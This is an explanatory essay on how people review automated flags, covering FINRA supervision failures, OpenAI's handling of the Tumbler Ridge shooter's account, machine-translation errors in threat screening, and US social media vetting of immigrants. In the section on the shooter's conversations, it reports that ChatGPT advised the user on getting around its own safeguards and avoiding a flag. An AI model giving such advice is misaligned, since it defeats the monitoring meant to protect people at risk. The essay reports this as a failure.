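Great Point Capital is a Chicago broker with about 200 representatives. One of them sent customers more than a thousand misleading emails about private placements, which are investments sold outside the public markets. Dozens of the emails falsely called the representative an investment banker. The firm's software flagged 130 of the emails, and supervisors marked all 130 "compliant", according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*.

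A supervisor who reads carefully is much less likely to wrongly accept a sales pitch 130 times than once, particularly when the false job title could be checked against the firm's own records. FINRA (2026) found that the supervisors did not escalate any of the emails or look further. The firm acted only after a regulator's request led to an internal investigation, and it then allowed the representative to resign. It neither admitted nor denied the findings but agreed to a $250,000 fine, which also covered failures in monitoring trades.

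The software missed at least 87% of the misleading emails, but a supervisor who confirmed one flag could have opened the representative's mailbox and found the rest. Reviewers who judge flags one at a time also don't see how many concern the same person. FINRA found that J.P. Morgan Securities failed to act properly on thousands of alerts about the customers of a single representative.

Velocity, another broker, did the same with alerts about possible market manipulation. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* reports that the firm closed more than 147,000 of nearly 150,000 alerts without investigation, about a third of them on the day they appeared. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures*, which seems to describe the same case, adds that the firm closed many in bulk and had no written guidance on how to assess them.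 A reviewer can dismiss a batch of flagged emails as easily as these trade alerts.

Regulators can sometimes prove that nobody reviewed the messages, if the software keeps a log. Thaddeus North, the compliance chief of a Connecticut broker with about 50 representatives, was responsible for reading samples of their messages. The archive software recorded each search he made and how many messages he opened. Between July 2009 and August 2011 he reviewed emails 36 times, and in 13 of those months he reviewed none. He never looked at the staff's Bloomberg messages and chats, because he didn't know they needed a separate search. The firm's written procedures still had the template's placeholder, "ENTER PERCENTAGE OR OTHER DEFINABLE SAMPLE SIZE", in place of a sample size.

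Regulators publish cases like these because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often reviewers close flags unread. But FINRA seems to think the problem goes beyond a few firms. Its latest oversight report found that reviews of electronic communications are often too shallow, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

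### Why a mostly false queue teaches dismissal

Suppose 1% of flags are correct and a tired reviewer closes 50 of them unread. The chance that all 50 decisions were right is 60%. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag will probably never hear about it, but a colleague wrongly accused of misconduct will complain the same day. Reviewers therefore learn from experience to dismiss flags, which adds to the rarity effect.

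A reviewer who dismisses flags unread makes the same mistake as one who confirms them unread, because neither separates correct flags from wrong ones. Suppose one reviewer confirms 98% of flags and another dismisses 98%, both without reading them. The first confirms 98% of the correct flags and 98% of the wrong ones, while the second confirms 2% of each. In signal detection terms, both have a sensitivity of zero and only their criteria differ (−2.05 and +2.05).

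A reviewer who ignores the content of messages can still look competent in the right queue. Someone who upholds a random 98% of flags is right 96% of the time if 98% of the flags are correct, and so is someone who dismisses a random 98% if 98% of the flags are wrong. If they swapped queues, each would be wrong 96% of the time.

Whether a reviewer falls into confirming or dismissing flags without reading them depends on how often the flags are correct and on the penalties for each kind of mistake. Let p be the share of flags that are correct, M the reviewer's penalty for dismissing a real threat, and W the penalty for confirming a wrong flag. The expected penalty is (1 − p) × W for confirming an unread flag and p × M for dismissing it, so confirming has the lower expected penalty when p is greater than W/(W + M).

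| Cost to the reviewer of dismissing a real threat | Precision above which it is cheaper to confirm unread flags |
|---|---|
| Same as confirming a wrong flag | 50% |
| 10 times as high | 9% |
| 100 times as high | 1% |

If the firms in the A-Team interviews are right that between 1% and 10% of their flags are correct, a change in penalties could push a hurried reviewer toward escalating or toward dismissing. The costs in the formula are those the reviewer expects to bear, which may be very different from the harm done. A contractor at Gaggle risks almost nothing by escalating when in doubt, while a reviewer at a broker may face extra paperwork and a quarrel with a colleague who brings in a lot of money.

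The penalty for a missed problem also tends to come late and fall on the firm. Great Point settled in April 2026 over emails that a representative sent between May 2019 and February 2022 (FX News Group, *FINRA imposes $250k fine on Great Point Capital for alleged rule violations*). J.P. Morgan Securities settled the same day, six years after its customers' losses. It paid a $3.25 million fine and has paid more than $55 million to customers who complained. The people who ignored the alerts may have changed jobs by then.

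Raising the penalty for missed threats could lead reviewers who dismiss every flag to confirm every flag instead, still without reading them. To reward reading, a manager has to penalise both missed threats and false alarms, which requires knowing the right answer for at least some flags. Great Point had no procedure for a supervisor to review the trade alerts that junior staff closed, so nobody could have noticed either mistake.

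### How OpenAI reviews conversations

People mention violence to ChatGPT for many reasons, such as writing a thriller, asking about the news or being furious with an ex-husband. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company looks for the few who may intend to act violently. Software scans conversations and account behaviour using classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. When it flags an exchange, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time.

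The reviewer can dismiss the flag, treat it as low priority, find a rule violation or escalate it for closer review. Serious violations lead to a ban, which the user can appeal. A few cases are investigated more thoroughly, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and mental health experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

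In principle, reading the whole conversation makes for a much better review than spending 12 seconds on a sentence, but it takes much longer. Someone reading four words a second needs about 21 minutes for a 5,000-word conversation. OpenAI does not state how long its reviewers get or what share of flags they dismiss.

People have good reason to object if the police visit them because of a short story. In 2025, OpenAI's published policy was that it "may refer" cases to law enforcement if they involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Futurism asked how the company would stop someone from impersonating another person and typing threats into ChatGPT to send armed officers to the victim's house.

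### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, she had described scenes of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

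On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. About 25 people were injured.

OpenAI said it had considered a referral but that the account did not meet its threshold, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company keeps the threshold high because police arriving unannounced can distress the account holder and because referrals raise privacy concerns.

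Unlike the supervisors at Great Point, OpenAI's staff appear to have read the messages and argued about how much evidence the company should require before it called the police. More reading time might have made no difference, because the threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and a threat can be credible long before it is imminent. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who was sure that the user would attack someone one day might have had to conclude that the risk was not imminent. Yet those months were when the police, a doctor or her family would have had the most time to act.

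The case for a high threshold is that most people who write disturbing things never hurt anyone. If one in 1,000 users banned for violent conversations would go on to attack someone, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who would not attack anyone for each one who would. The true proportion could be very different, but the public heard about this account only because its owner killed people, and it doesn't hear about banned users who did no harm.

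OpenAI also had fewer options than a school. Gaggle can send a worrying message to a principal, who can talk to the student that morning, but OpenAI had no equivalent contact. When it banned Van Rootselaar, it told her that she had broken the rules but alerted nobody who could help her. She evaded the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her. In its April document, the company said it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact to receive notifications, but this would help only with users who sign up.

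### After the shooting

Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister in February. She promised better detection of banned users who return, stronger protocols for contacting the police and a direct contact for Canadian police forces. The April document describes the referral criteria as "flexible", because a user may pose an imminent and credible risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The criteria still include the words "imminent and credible", so their effect depends on how staff interpret them.

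Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. Seven families sued the company in April, and 30 people who were at the school did so in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved and denied that public relations had played any part.

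British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* describes the province's similar claim that reviewers recommended a referral and leaders applied a "higher threshold". None of these claims has been proven. But the lawsuits have made missing a threat much more expensive for OpenAI, so it has a reason to refer more users. Unless its reviewers also get better at telling a plan from a fantasy, more of those referrals will be mistaken.

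No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the decision not to call the police. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October, the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation is about how OpenAI used personal information and whether ChatGPT's answers could influence behaviour, so it may not address the decision not to call the police.

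The conversations would be the best evidence of what the reviewers knew. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that OpenAI gave them to the RCMP after the shooting but refused to give them to the province. Mother Jones has published details of some of them, including ChatGPT's advice on how to get around its own safeguards and avoid a flag. If Van Rootselaar followed that advice, some of her messages may never have reached a reviewer. In November, the province's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming government to continue the lawsuit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

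## Officials reading machine translations of messages in languages they do not know

An immigration officer reviewing a post in Pashto may have only a machine translation from which to decide whether the writer is dangerous. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, could argue about Jesse Van Rootselaar's account because they could read what she had written. More time would have let Gaggle's contractors read the rest of a conversation, but an officer who spent another ten minutes on the Pashto post would still have only the same English sentence.

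### Why a wrong translation looks right

Researchers judge translations by fluency (how natural they sound) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning they keep). Readers who don't know the original language can judge only fluency. Older translation software often produced garbled English, which was at least a sign that something had gone wrong. Newer systems write smooth sentences even when they get the meaning wrong, and sometimes the result has little to do with the original, as Martindale and Carpuat (2025) explain in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*.

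Martindale's dissertation, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, found that whether people believe a translation they can't check depends mostly on its fluency. Plausibility also matters, but it offers little protection in this work because an officer looking for threats will find a threat plausible.

Suppose an agency scans 10,000 foreign-language posts, one of which is a real threat, and the translation software makes one harmless post in 1,000 read like a threat. If it translates the real threat correctly, the officer gets 11 alarming posts, ten of them mistranslated. The officer can't tell them apart by reading carefully, because all 11 contain a threat in plain English. A second reviewer who reads the same translations will probably agree with the first, even without knowing the first reviewer's decision, so a second check would miss the mistakes. If the flagging software also works from the translation,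 the same mistranslation can cause both the alarming text and the flag, although the officer may take them for two pieces of evidence.

### How the meaning gets lost

The first example below comes from an experiment in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The others illustrate what can go wrong, and good software will translate some of them correctly.

| Problem | What the writer wrote | English on the screen | What the writer meant |
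|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated word | "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" (Spanish) | "Write letters and signs of many languages" | I stepped on letters and signs in many languages |
| Lost negation | "No le voy a hacer daño" (Spanish) | "I'm going to hurt him" | I'm not going to hurt him |
| Slang | "Lo pasamos bomba" (Spanish, in Spain) | "We passed it bomb" | We had a great time |
| Dialect | "Allah ya'tik al-'afya" (Arabic) | "May God give you fire" | May God give you good health |
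| Religious idiom | "Allahu akbar" (Arabic) | "God is greatest" | Joy, grief, shock or prayer, though attackers have shouted it too |

Losing a "not" is probably the most dangerous of these errors, because the English reads naturally but means the opposite of the original. The slang example produces odd English, which might make an officer hesitate. The last word of the dialect example means "health" in Syria and Lebanon, where people use the phrase to thank someone for their work, but "fire" in Morocco.

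The translation of the religious phrase is correct, so better software wouldn't help. The officer needs someone who knows how people use the phrase, and fluent Arabic may not be enough for that, as with Meta's moderators.

How often such errors occur depends heavily on the language. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), three annotators judged 30 machine translations from English into Urdu and 30 into Spanish. At least two annotators found major errors in 28 of the Urdu translations and five of the Spanish ones. The samples are small, and officials usually need translations into English, which software tends to do better. Software probably translates Pashto no better than Urdu, since it has less Pashto text to learn from. Arabic dialects pose a further problem because they have no standard spelling.

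An agency could estimate how often its machine translations are wrong by asking a speaker of the language to check a few hundred translations of the kind of post its officers read. An error rate measured on news articles would probably be too low, because journalists use less slang.

### The "good morning" arrest

On October 15, 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself on Facebook from a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. He was smiling next to a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette in his hand. He wrote "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*.

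Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man on suspicion of incitement over a Facebook post that said "good morning". Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that police realised the mistake while interrogating him, and The Independent adds that they released him after a few hours.

Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police confirmed a mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper's details, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Facebook admitted that "our translation systems made an error" in a statement quoted in The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’*.

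The cause of the error is less clear. Magid writes that only one letter separates the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" from the phrase for "hurt them". The New Arab's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian after Facebook translates 'Good morning' to 'Attack them'* reports no similarity, but it compared the Arabic greeting with the Hebrew and English translations. Both could be right, and Facebook's software may have misread a greeting in dialect as a different Arabic phrase.

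The police had some reason for concern, because attackers had used bulldozers and other vehicles against Israelis. The rest of the post did not help them notice the error, because its photo of a man next to a bulldozer seemed to support the translation "attack them". The post actually said "good morning", and the man was having a coffee before work.

Any Arabic speaker could have cleared this up in a few seconds, and Israel has many, including in the police. The worker's interrogators could at least ask him what he had written, but an official reading a refugee's posts from another continent may decide without asking.

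### Google Translate and refugees' posts

In September 2019, ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can’t Replace Human Translators* reported that US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides refugee applications, had told its officers to translate refugees' social media posts with free online tools. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, had obtained an internal manual through a public records request. The manual called the free services of Google, Yahoo, Bing and other search engines "the most efficient approach" to translating foreign content and gave step-by-step instructions for using Google's, according to Splinter's *Federal Immigration Office Using Google Translate To Investigate Immigrants' Social Media Posts*. It acknowledged that such tools might not provide the best translations (Radio Free's *US Government Using Google Translate to Screen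 Refugees*, 2019).

The Daily Beast's *Immigration Officials Have Used Google Translate While Vetting Refugees* notes Google's own warning that its tool was not "intended to replace human translators". Language experts told ProPublica that free translation services were a poor fit for posts with slang or subtle meanings. Betsy Fisher, the refugee group's director of strategy, told The Register (2019) that translating these posts "can mean life or death for refugees" who are trying to rejoin their families.

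USCIS replied that checking social media was common sense and that information from it would not, "by itself", be a basis for denying resettlement, according to Graphic Online's *US uses Google Translate to vet refugees*. This safeguards against the simplest mistake, refusing someone because of one bad translation. It is also reasonable to use free software to decide which posts need a professional translator.

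A mistranslated post can change the outcome of a doubtful case. An officer who has read a greeting mistranslated as "hurt them" may be more suspicious in the interview and take an ordinary slip about dates for a lie. The officer could then refuse the application because of the dates, and the applicant would have no chance to explain the greeting.

USCIS may have changed its manual since 2019, and translation software has improved. Fewer translation errors should mean fewer wrongly suspected refugees, but officers will find the remaining errors harder to spot because newer systems produce more fluent English.

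### English summaries of foreign tips

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), receives tips from the public through a web form. Since May 2025 it has processed them with language models, using a system it bought from the data company Palantir. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory of its AI systems, the model writes a short summary of each tip, known as a BLUF ("bottom line up front"), and recommends a category from a fixed list of case types. The system is meant to save analysts time and help them find urgent tips sooner.

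The summary of a tip is always in English. If the tip is in another language, the analyst can click a button to translate the sender's full account of the alleged violation. ICE uses commercial models without further training on its own data.

Here the software both translates the message and recommends a category for it, and the analyst sees only the result. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) warns that translation inside a larger process can be hidden from people, which makes its reliability even harder for them to judge. If someone writes in Spanish that a neighbour "has never hidden anyone", and the model misses the "never", the analyst will read in fluent English that the neighbour has hidden someone. A full translation might contain other sentences that don't fit the accusation, but a summary can leave them out. The recommended category then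 affects the analyst like any other label that a reviewer sees before the text.

DHS rated the system "not high-impact". The federal definition of high-impact AI, quoted in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. DHS gave 35 of its law enforcement systems that rating in 2025.

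The lower rating makes sense if analysts read every tip before acting on it, because the summary then only helps them decide what to read first. But analysts who don't know a tip's language have to click the button to read it, and what they get is another machine translation. ICE could log how often analysts click the button before passing a foreign-language tip to an investigator. If they rarely do, the summary is the main basis for how the tip is handled, at least until an investigator checks the facts.

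### Whether people notice the errors

Xiao and colleagues tested this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors used four short messages to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the museum. For each message, they saw the Spanish text, an English translation and two pictures, and chose the picture that matched. The second and third translations contained errors.

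The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate the faulty translations reliably worse than the correct ones, even when the English was clumsy ("Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase"). Those who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, and only those with a high level of Spanish noticed both. When an error pointed to the wrong picture, people with little or no Spanish chose that picture more often but felt about as confident as before. An officer who learned some Spanish at school may therefore be no less likely to be misled by a wrong translation than one who learned none.

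The researchers concluded that people who didn't know Spanish relied on the translations mainly because they didn't know what else to do. After losing points to a misleading error, museum visitors compared the English with the Spanish more, but the comparison didn't help those who weren't proficient in Spanish. An officer would probably try harder than the visitors, who had nothing at stake, but would still not know the language.

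Practice may not make up for not knowing the language. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 45 online workers listen to French recordings and read machine translations of them. The workers chose which sentences to send to a professional before a question-answering program used the English text. They earned points when the program answered correctly and lost some for each sentence they sent.

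Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at spotting the sentences that mattered. The 13 with only basic French did not improve, and they tended to send more sentences to be safe. Officials have even less chance to learn because they get no score.

An agency might put the original text next to the translation so that officers can look for differences. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, found limits to this in an experiment where 306 people saw the source and the translation side by side. Some translations aimed at easy reading, and researchers had revised others to keep more of the original. People rated the more faithful translations higher when the source was a simple story, but their ratings showed no reliable difference when it was difficult literary or philosophical prose. Social media posts are a different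 kind of text, but they can be just as hard to follow for someone who doesn't know the people or the quarrel.

### Back-translation, highlights and quality scores

Back-translation is a popular way to check a text in a language one can't read. Software translates the original into that language and then back, and the user compares the result with the original.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared it with three other aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give to a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants decided first without an aid and then with one.

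| Aid | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|
| Table of questions, answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 69.3% |
| Coloured highlights on suspected errors | 64.7% |

All the aids except the highlights clearly improved people's decisions, but with most of them people were still better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

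The two best aids in the experiment, back-translation and the question table, suit people who know the original language. Ki's participants could compare the English original with its English back-translation, but an officer with a Pashto post would get a second Pashto text, which they can't read either. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation wouldn't suit such readers and that the question table would need a redesign. That leaves the highlights and the written explanations, the two weakest aids.

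Highlights can also make people too cautious. In Han's experiment, participants who saw them got the most correct answers (70%, compared with about 65% without any aid) but earned the fewest points, because they often sent every highlighted sentence to the professional. The highlighting software could also compare the translation with a correct English version, which no officer's software would have.

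Errors are much harder to find automatically without a reference translation. Martindale and Carpuat note that the best entries in a 2023 competition to mark the wrong parts of translations had F1 scores below 0.3. Scores for whole sentences are often poorly calibrated, and they don't show which word to doubt. An officer who sees "85% reliable" above "I'm going to hurt him" can't tell whether the doubtful part is "hurt" or a missing "not".

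Earlier studies of these aids had mixed results. Ki and colleagues recount that Zouhar and colleagues (2021) found that back-translation made people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. In clinical settings, Mehandru and colleagues (2023) found that it helped people detect critical errors better than quality scores did. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), Martindale and Carpuat found that clumsy translations damaged people's trust more than misleading ones, the opposite of what they had expected. People reacted strongly to bad English but much less to a wrong meaning in good English.

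### Intelligence analysts and Persian comments

Martindale and Carpuat's 2025 experiment is the closest to the work of an official. Its 26 participants were analysts at a US intelligence agency who regularly used machine translation to sort foreign texts and knew little or none of the language. They read Persian comments from Iranian news sites and decided which were about the war in Ukraine or the armed groups Hezbollah and ISIS, and whether each writer was for or against the side or group in question.

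Analysts with one translation scored nearly 80% on identifying whom a comment was about and 70.5% on the writer's attitude. The researchers deliberately included badly translated comments, and short online comments are hard to follow, so analysts might do better with longer texts. But even with an adequate translation, analysts scored only 72.5% on attitude, compared with 67.7% with a poor one, so much of the difficulty was in understanding the conversation, which a better translation would not fix.

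The researchers then gave some analysts a second translation from a different system. Where the two disagreed, the analysts had a reason to doubt both. The researchers estimated that someone who would judge a comment's relevance correctly 75% of the time with one translation would do so about 87% of the time with two. Adding a translation from an old-fashioned system that works word by word from dictionaries raised the figure from 75% to about 82%, and it also helped analysts spot names.

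Neither addition made analysts reliably better at judging the writer's attitude. That judgment is the most important one for a threat reviewer, because "ISIS" appears both in posts that praise the group and in posts by people who fled it.

Intelligence analysts normally use machine translation only to decide what to send to a human translator, and don't base reports on it until someone who knows the language has checked it. Martindale and Carpuat recommend keeping this rule. Under it, a speaker of the language has to read only the messages that somebody might act on. In the example of 10,000 posts, a speaker would read 11, which would take 22 minutes at two minutes each. Reading all 10,000 would take about 333 hours.

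The rule does not address real threats that the software has mistranslated as harmless. A speaker of the language could find these only by also reading some of the dismissed posts.

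## Automated social media screening of visa holders and immigrants in the United States

The officers who ran refugees' posts through Google Translate were part of a larger effort to check immigrants' social media, which DHS began testing in 2015. Since 2025 the government has extended these checks to students, skilled workers and people who already hold visas. Its documents are fairly clear about whose accounts officials check, but contain much less information about how often software picks out the posts or how long anyone spends reading them.

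### Pilots without a definition of success

After the December 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, 25 senators asked DHS to expand its checks of visa applicants' social media for links to terrorism. USCIS began a pilot that month, using a search tool on a limited number of applicants. In April 2016 it started another pilot with a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and asked applicants to volunteer their user names.

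*DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), a report by the DHS inspector general, reports that the accounts the DARPA tool found did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check its results by hand. USCIS concluded that searching by hand worked better.

Reading the posts carefully doesn't help if the account isn't the applicant's. Suppose one in five of the accounts a tool finds belongs to a stranger with a similar name, and strangers are as likely as applicants to post threats. One in five of the threatening posts in the queue will then have nothing to do with the applicant. An officer would have to check the account's photographs, home town and friends against what is known about the applicant before judging the posts.

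The inspector general's main criticism was that the pilots had no criteria for success. USCIS counted how many applicants had confirmed, likely or unconfirmed accounts without deciding what number would be a good result. It rejected the DARPA tool for its low "match confidence" without setting an acceptable level. ICE, which began its own pilot in August 2016, planned to collect some useful measurements but had no plan for using them to judge the results. The inspectors could not assess the pilots' procedures because there were no written ones.

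If a pilot screens 1,000 applicants and finds two worrying posts, the agency can't tell whether it was worthwhile without finding out whether ordinary background checks would have caught the same two people, how many worrying posts the pilot missed, and how many hours the screening took.

DHS accepted the criticism and promised to develop benchmarks. It also pointed out that neither the government nor private companies could do large-scale screening when the work began, which is a fair defence of an early pilot. The inspector general called the department's plans "partially responsive" and kept the recommendation open.

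According to the ACLU, USCIS's own documents also show that the vetting produced few or no results, with only a handful of flagged posts, although USCIS admitted that its threshold for flagging was low. One document said that officers would need "training and clear guidance" to tell which posts were security concerns. Real threats are rare, so a low count doesn't prove that the screening failed. The count may also be low because applicants in the first pilot had little presence on the platforms that USCIS's tool could search.

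Some supporters of tougher vetting also had doubts. *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accepts that social media contains useful information. But it notes that a terrorist can hand over a false or incomplete list of accounts, while officers spend their time sorting through the accounts of honest applicants.

### Whose accounts officials check now

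The best guide to the present system is UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the United Auto Workers and two other unions that oppose it. No court has tested its allegations, but for the basic rules it cites the State Department's own cables and announcements. In March 2025 the department sent a cable telling consular officers to carry out a "mandatory social media check" on applications for student and exchange visas. In May it tried stricter vetting on people going to Harvard, in June it extended this to all student and exchange applicants, and in December it added skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families.

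| Whose accounts | Who looks at them | What that person or agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Students, exchange visitors and skilled workers applying for visas | Consular officer | Whether to grant the visa |
| People applying for work permits, green cards or citizenship | USCIS officer | Whether to grant the benefit |
| People who already hold visas | DHS analysts and State Department officials | Whether to revoke the visa |
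| People ICE wants to find (planned in 2025) | Contractors | What goes in the file that ICE uses to plan an arrest |

A consular officer starts with an applicant's name, so in principle the officer can review the account without seeing a machine verdict. That is closer to blind review than anything at Gaggle or Meta, but it takes a lot of time. The complaint cites an NBC News report that a DHS task force was using software to go through the social media histories of an estimated 1.5 million foreign students. At five minutes per student, manual review would take 125,000 hours, or about 70 officers working full-time for a year.

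Some accounts can't be read because their owners keep them private. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, the unions allege that the State Department requires people renewing visas to make their profiles public and counts a refusal against them. If so, a privacy setting can count against an applicant, and the officer has no posts to read that might clear the applicant.

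The third group in the table is by far the largest. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that the administration was reviewing all 55 million people with US visas for violations, which could include crimes or overstaying. The figure therefore doesn't mean that software reads 55 million people's posts, though the unions argue that the government's tools could do so.

If software scanned all visa holders with the same error rates as in the million-message example, and one in 100,000 was planning violence, it would produce about 550,000 flags, of which 495 would be correct. Reviewers who rejected 95% of the wrong flags would still confirm about 27,500 flags on people who were not planning violence.

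### Tools that find people and tools that judge posts

Companies sell the government several kinds of software, which the lawsuit and press reports often discuss together. Some of it finds people or connects records about them. ICE justified buying a product from Penlink, a surveillance company, by arguing that linking subjects and spotting patterns as Penlink's tools do "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogues federal immigration policies, Palantir is building ImmigrationOS for ICE to help identify and arrest people the agency has prioritised for removal, track people who leave by themselves and organise deportations.

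Other software scores what people write. The complaint cites a 2023 report by 404 Media, a technology news site, about a tool that DHS used to detect "sentiment and emotion". It also cites a report in The Intercept that ICE wanted to find online criticism of the agency as well as direct threats.

Sentiment is a poor measure of danger, because someone whose cousin has just been deported may write a furious post about ICE, and someone planning an attack may write a calm one about an office's opening hours. If 10,000 people post angrily about ICE and ten of them mean to hurt someone, a perfect anger detector would have a precision of 0.1% in identifying those ten. Its score may still affect an officer, because "negative, 94%" beside a post looks like a finding about its author.

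Federal spending on such technology has grown quickly. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* cites a Wall Street Journal report that DHS spent a record $425 million on surveillance technology in a year. In August 2026, the same newspaper reported that ICE had paid contractors millions to identify accounts it considered threats to the agency and had subpoenaed social media companies to learn who owned the accounts. Reddit objected, arguing that its users' speech was protected.

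### Thirty minutes for an urgent case

In October 2025, WIRED obtained planning records showing that ICE wanted contractors to work around the clock at two of its targeting centres, with 12 contractors in Williston, Vermont, and 16 in Santa Ana, California. They would have 30 minutes to review an urgent national security case and an hour for a high-priority one, according to NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*. ICE expected the top contractors to meet these deadlines 95% of the time.

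Half an hour is 150 times as long as the 12 seconds Gaggle's moderators described, but the contractors' job is much bigger. They would search Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, along with commercial databases of property records, phone bills and vehicle registrations, to compile a file on a person. ICE could also ask for information about relatives and co-workers to locate someone, VTDigger reports.

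At four words a second, someone who did nothing but read could get through 7,200 words in 30 minutes. A person who writes five 30-word posts a day produces about 55,000 words a year, which would take nearly four hours to read. The contractor would first have to confirm that the account belonged to the right person, which had been so difficult with the DARPA tool, and then skim the posts or search them for keywords. The half hour would also have to include translating any posts in another language.

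The deadline also seems to include the time a case spends waiting. If all 28 contractors worked 40 hours a week, an average of about three would be on duty at a time in Vermont and four in California. If three urgent cases reached one analyst together, each would get ten minutes. A target for meeting deadlines gives that analyst a reason to submit a doubtful match rather than miss the deadline, so ICE would need a separate check on accuracy, such as sampling finished files to test whether the accounts in them belonged to the right people.

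ICE said the plan would modernise its work and could reveal aliases, locations and patterns that older methods might miss. Latin Times' *ICE Wants to Build a 24/7 Social Media Surveillance Team* reports that the plan barred contractors from creating fake profiles and required them to keep their analysis on ICE's servers. Those rules protect against some abuses but don't help contractors distinguish threats from jokes.

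The plan was a request for information, which agencies use to find out what companies can offer before seeking bids. Work could have started in May 2026 at the earliest.

### What is known about "Catch and Revoke"

On March 6, 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was launching an initiative called "Catch and Revoke". AI would review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for sympathy with Hamas after its October 7, 2023, attack on Israel. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, officials would also search government databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students to find visa holders arrested at protests.

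"Catch and Revoke" is an official name. It appears in the title of a State Department cable of February 28, 2025, "Catch and Revoke: National Security Through Timely Processing of Visa Systems Messages", which a federal judge quoted in a ruling that September. The title suggests that officials wanted to work faster through notices about visa holders that were already in their computer systems. It doesn't mention AI or social media, but the program could include more than its title suggests.

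The claim that the program uses AI rests mainly on Axios. The unions also state in their complaint that the program "includes AI-assisted reviews", but they are quoting Axios, so the complaint is not a separate source. The March 2025 cable on student visas shows that the department required social media checks, but not that it used AI for them, since an officer could do a check by opening Instagram.

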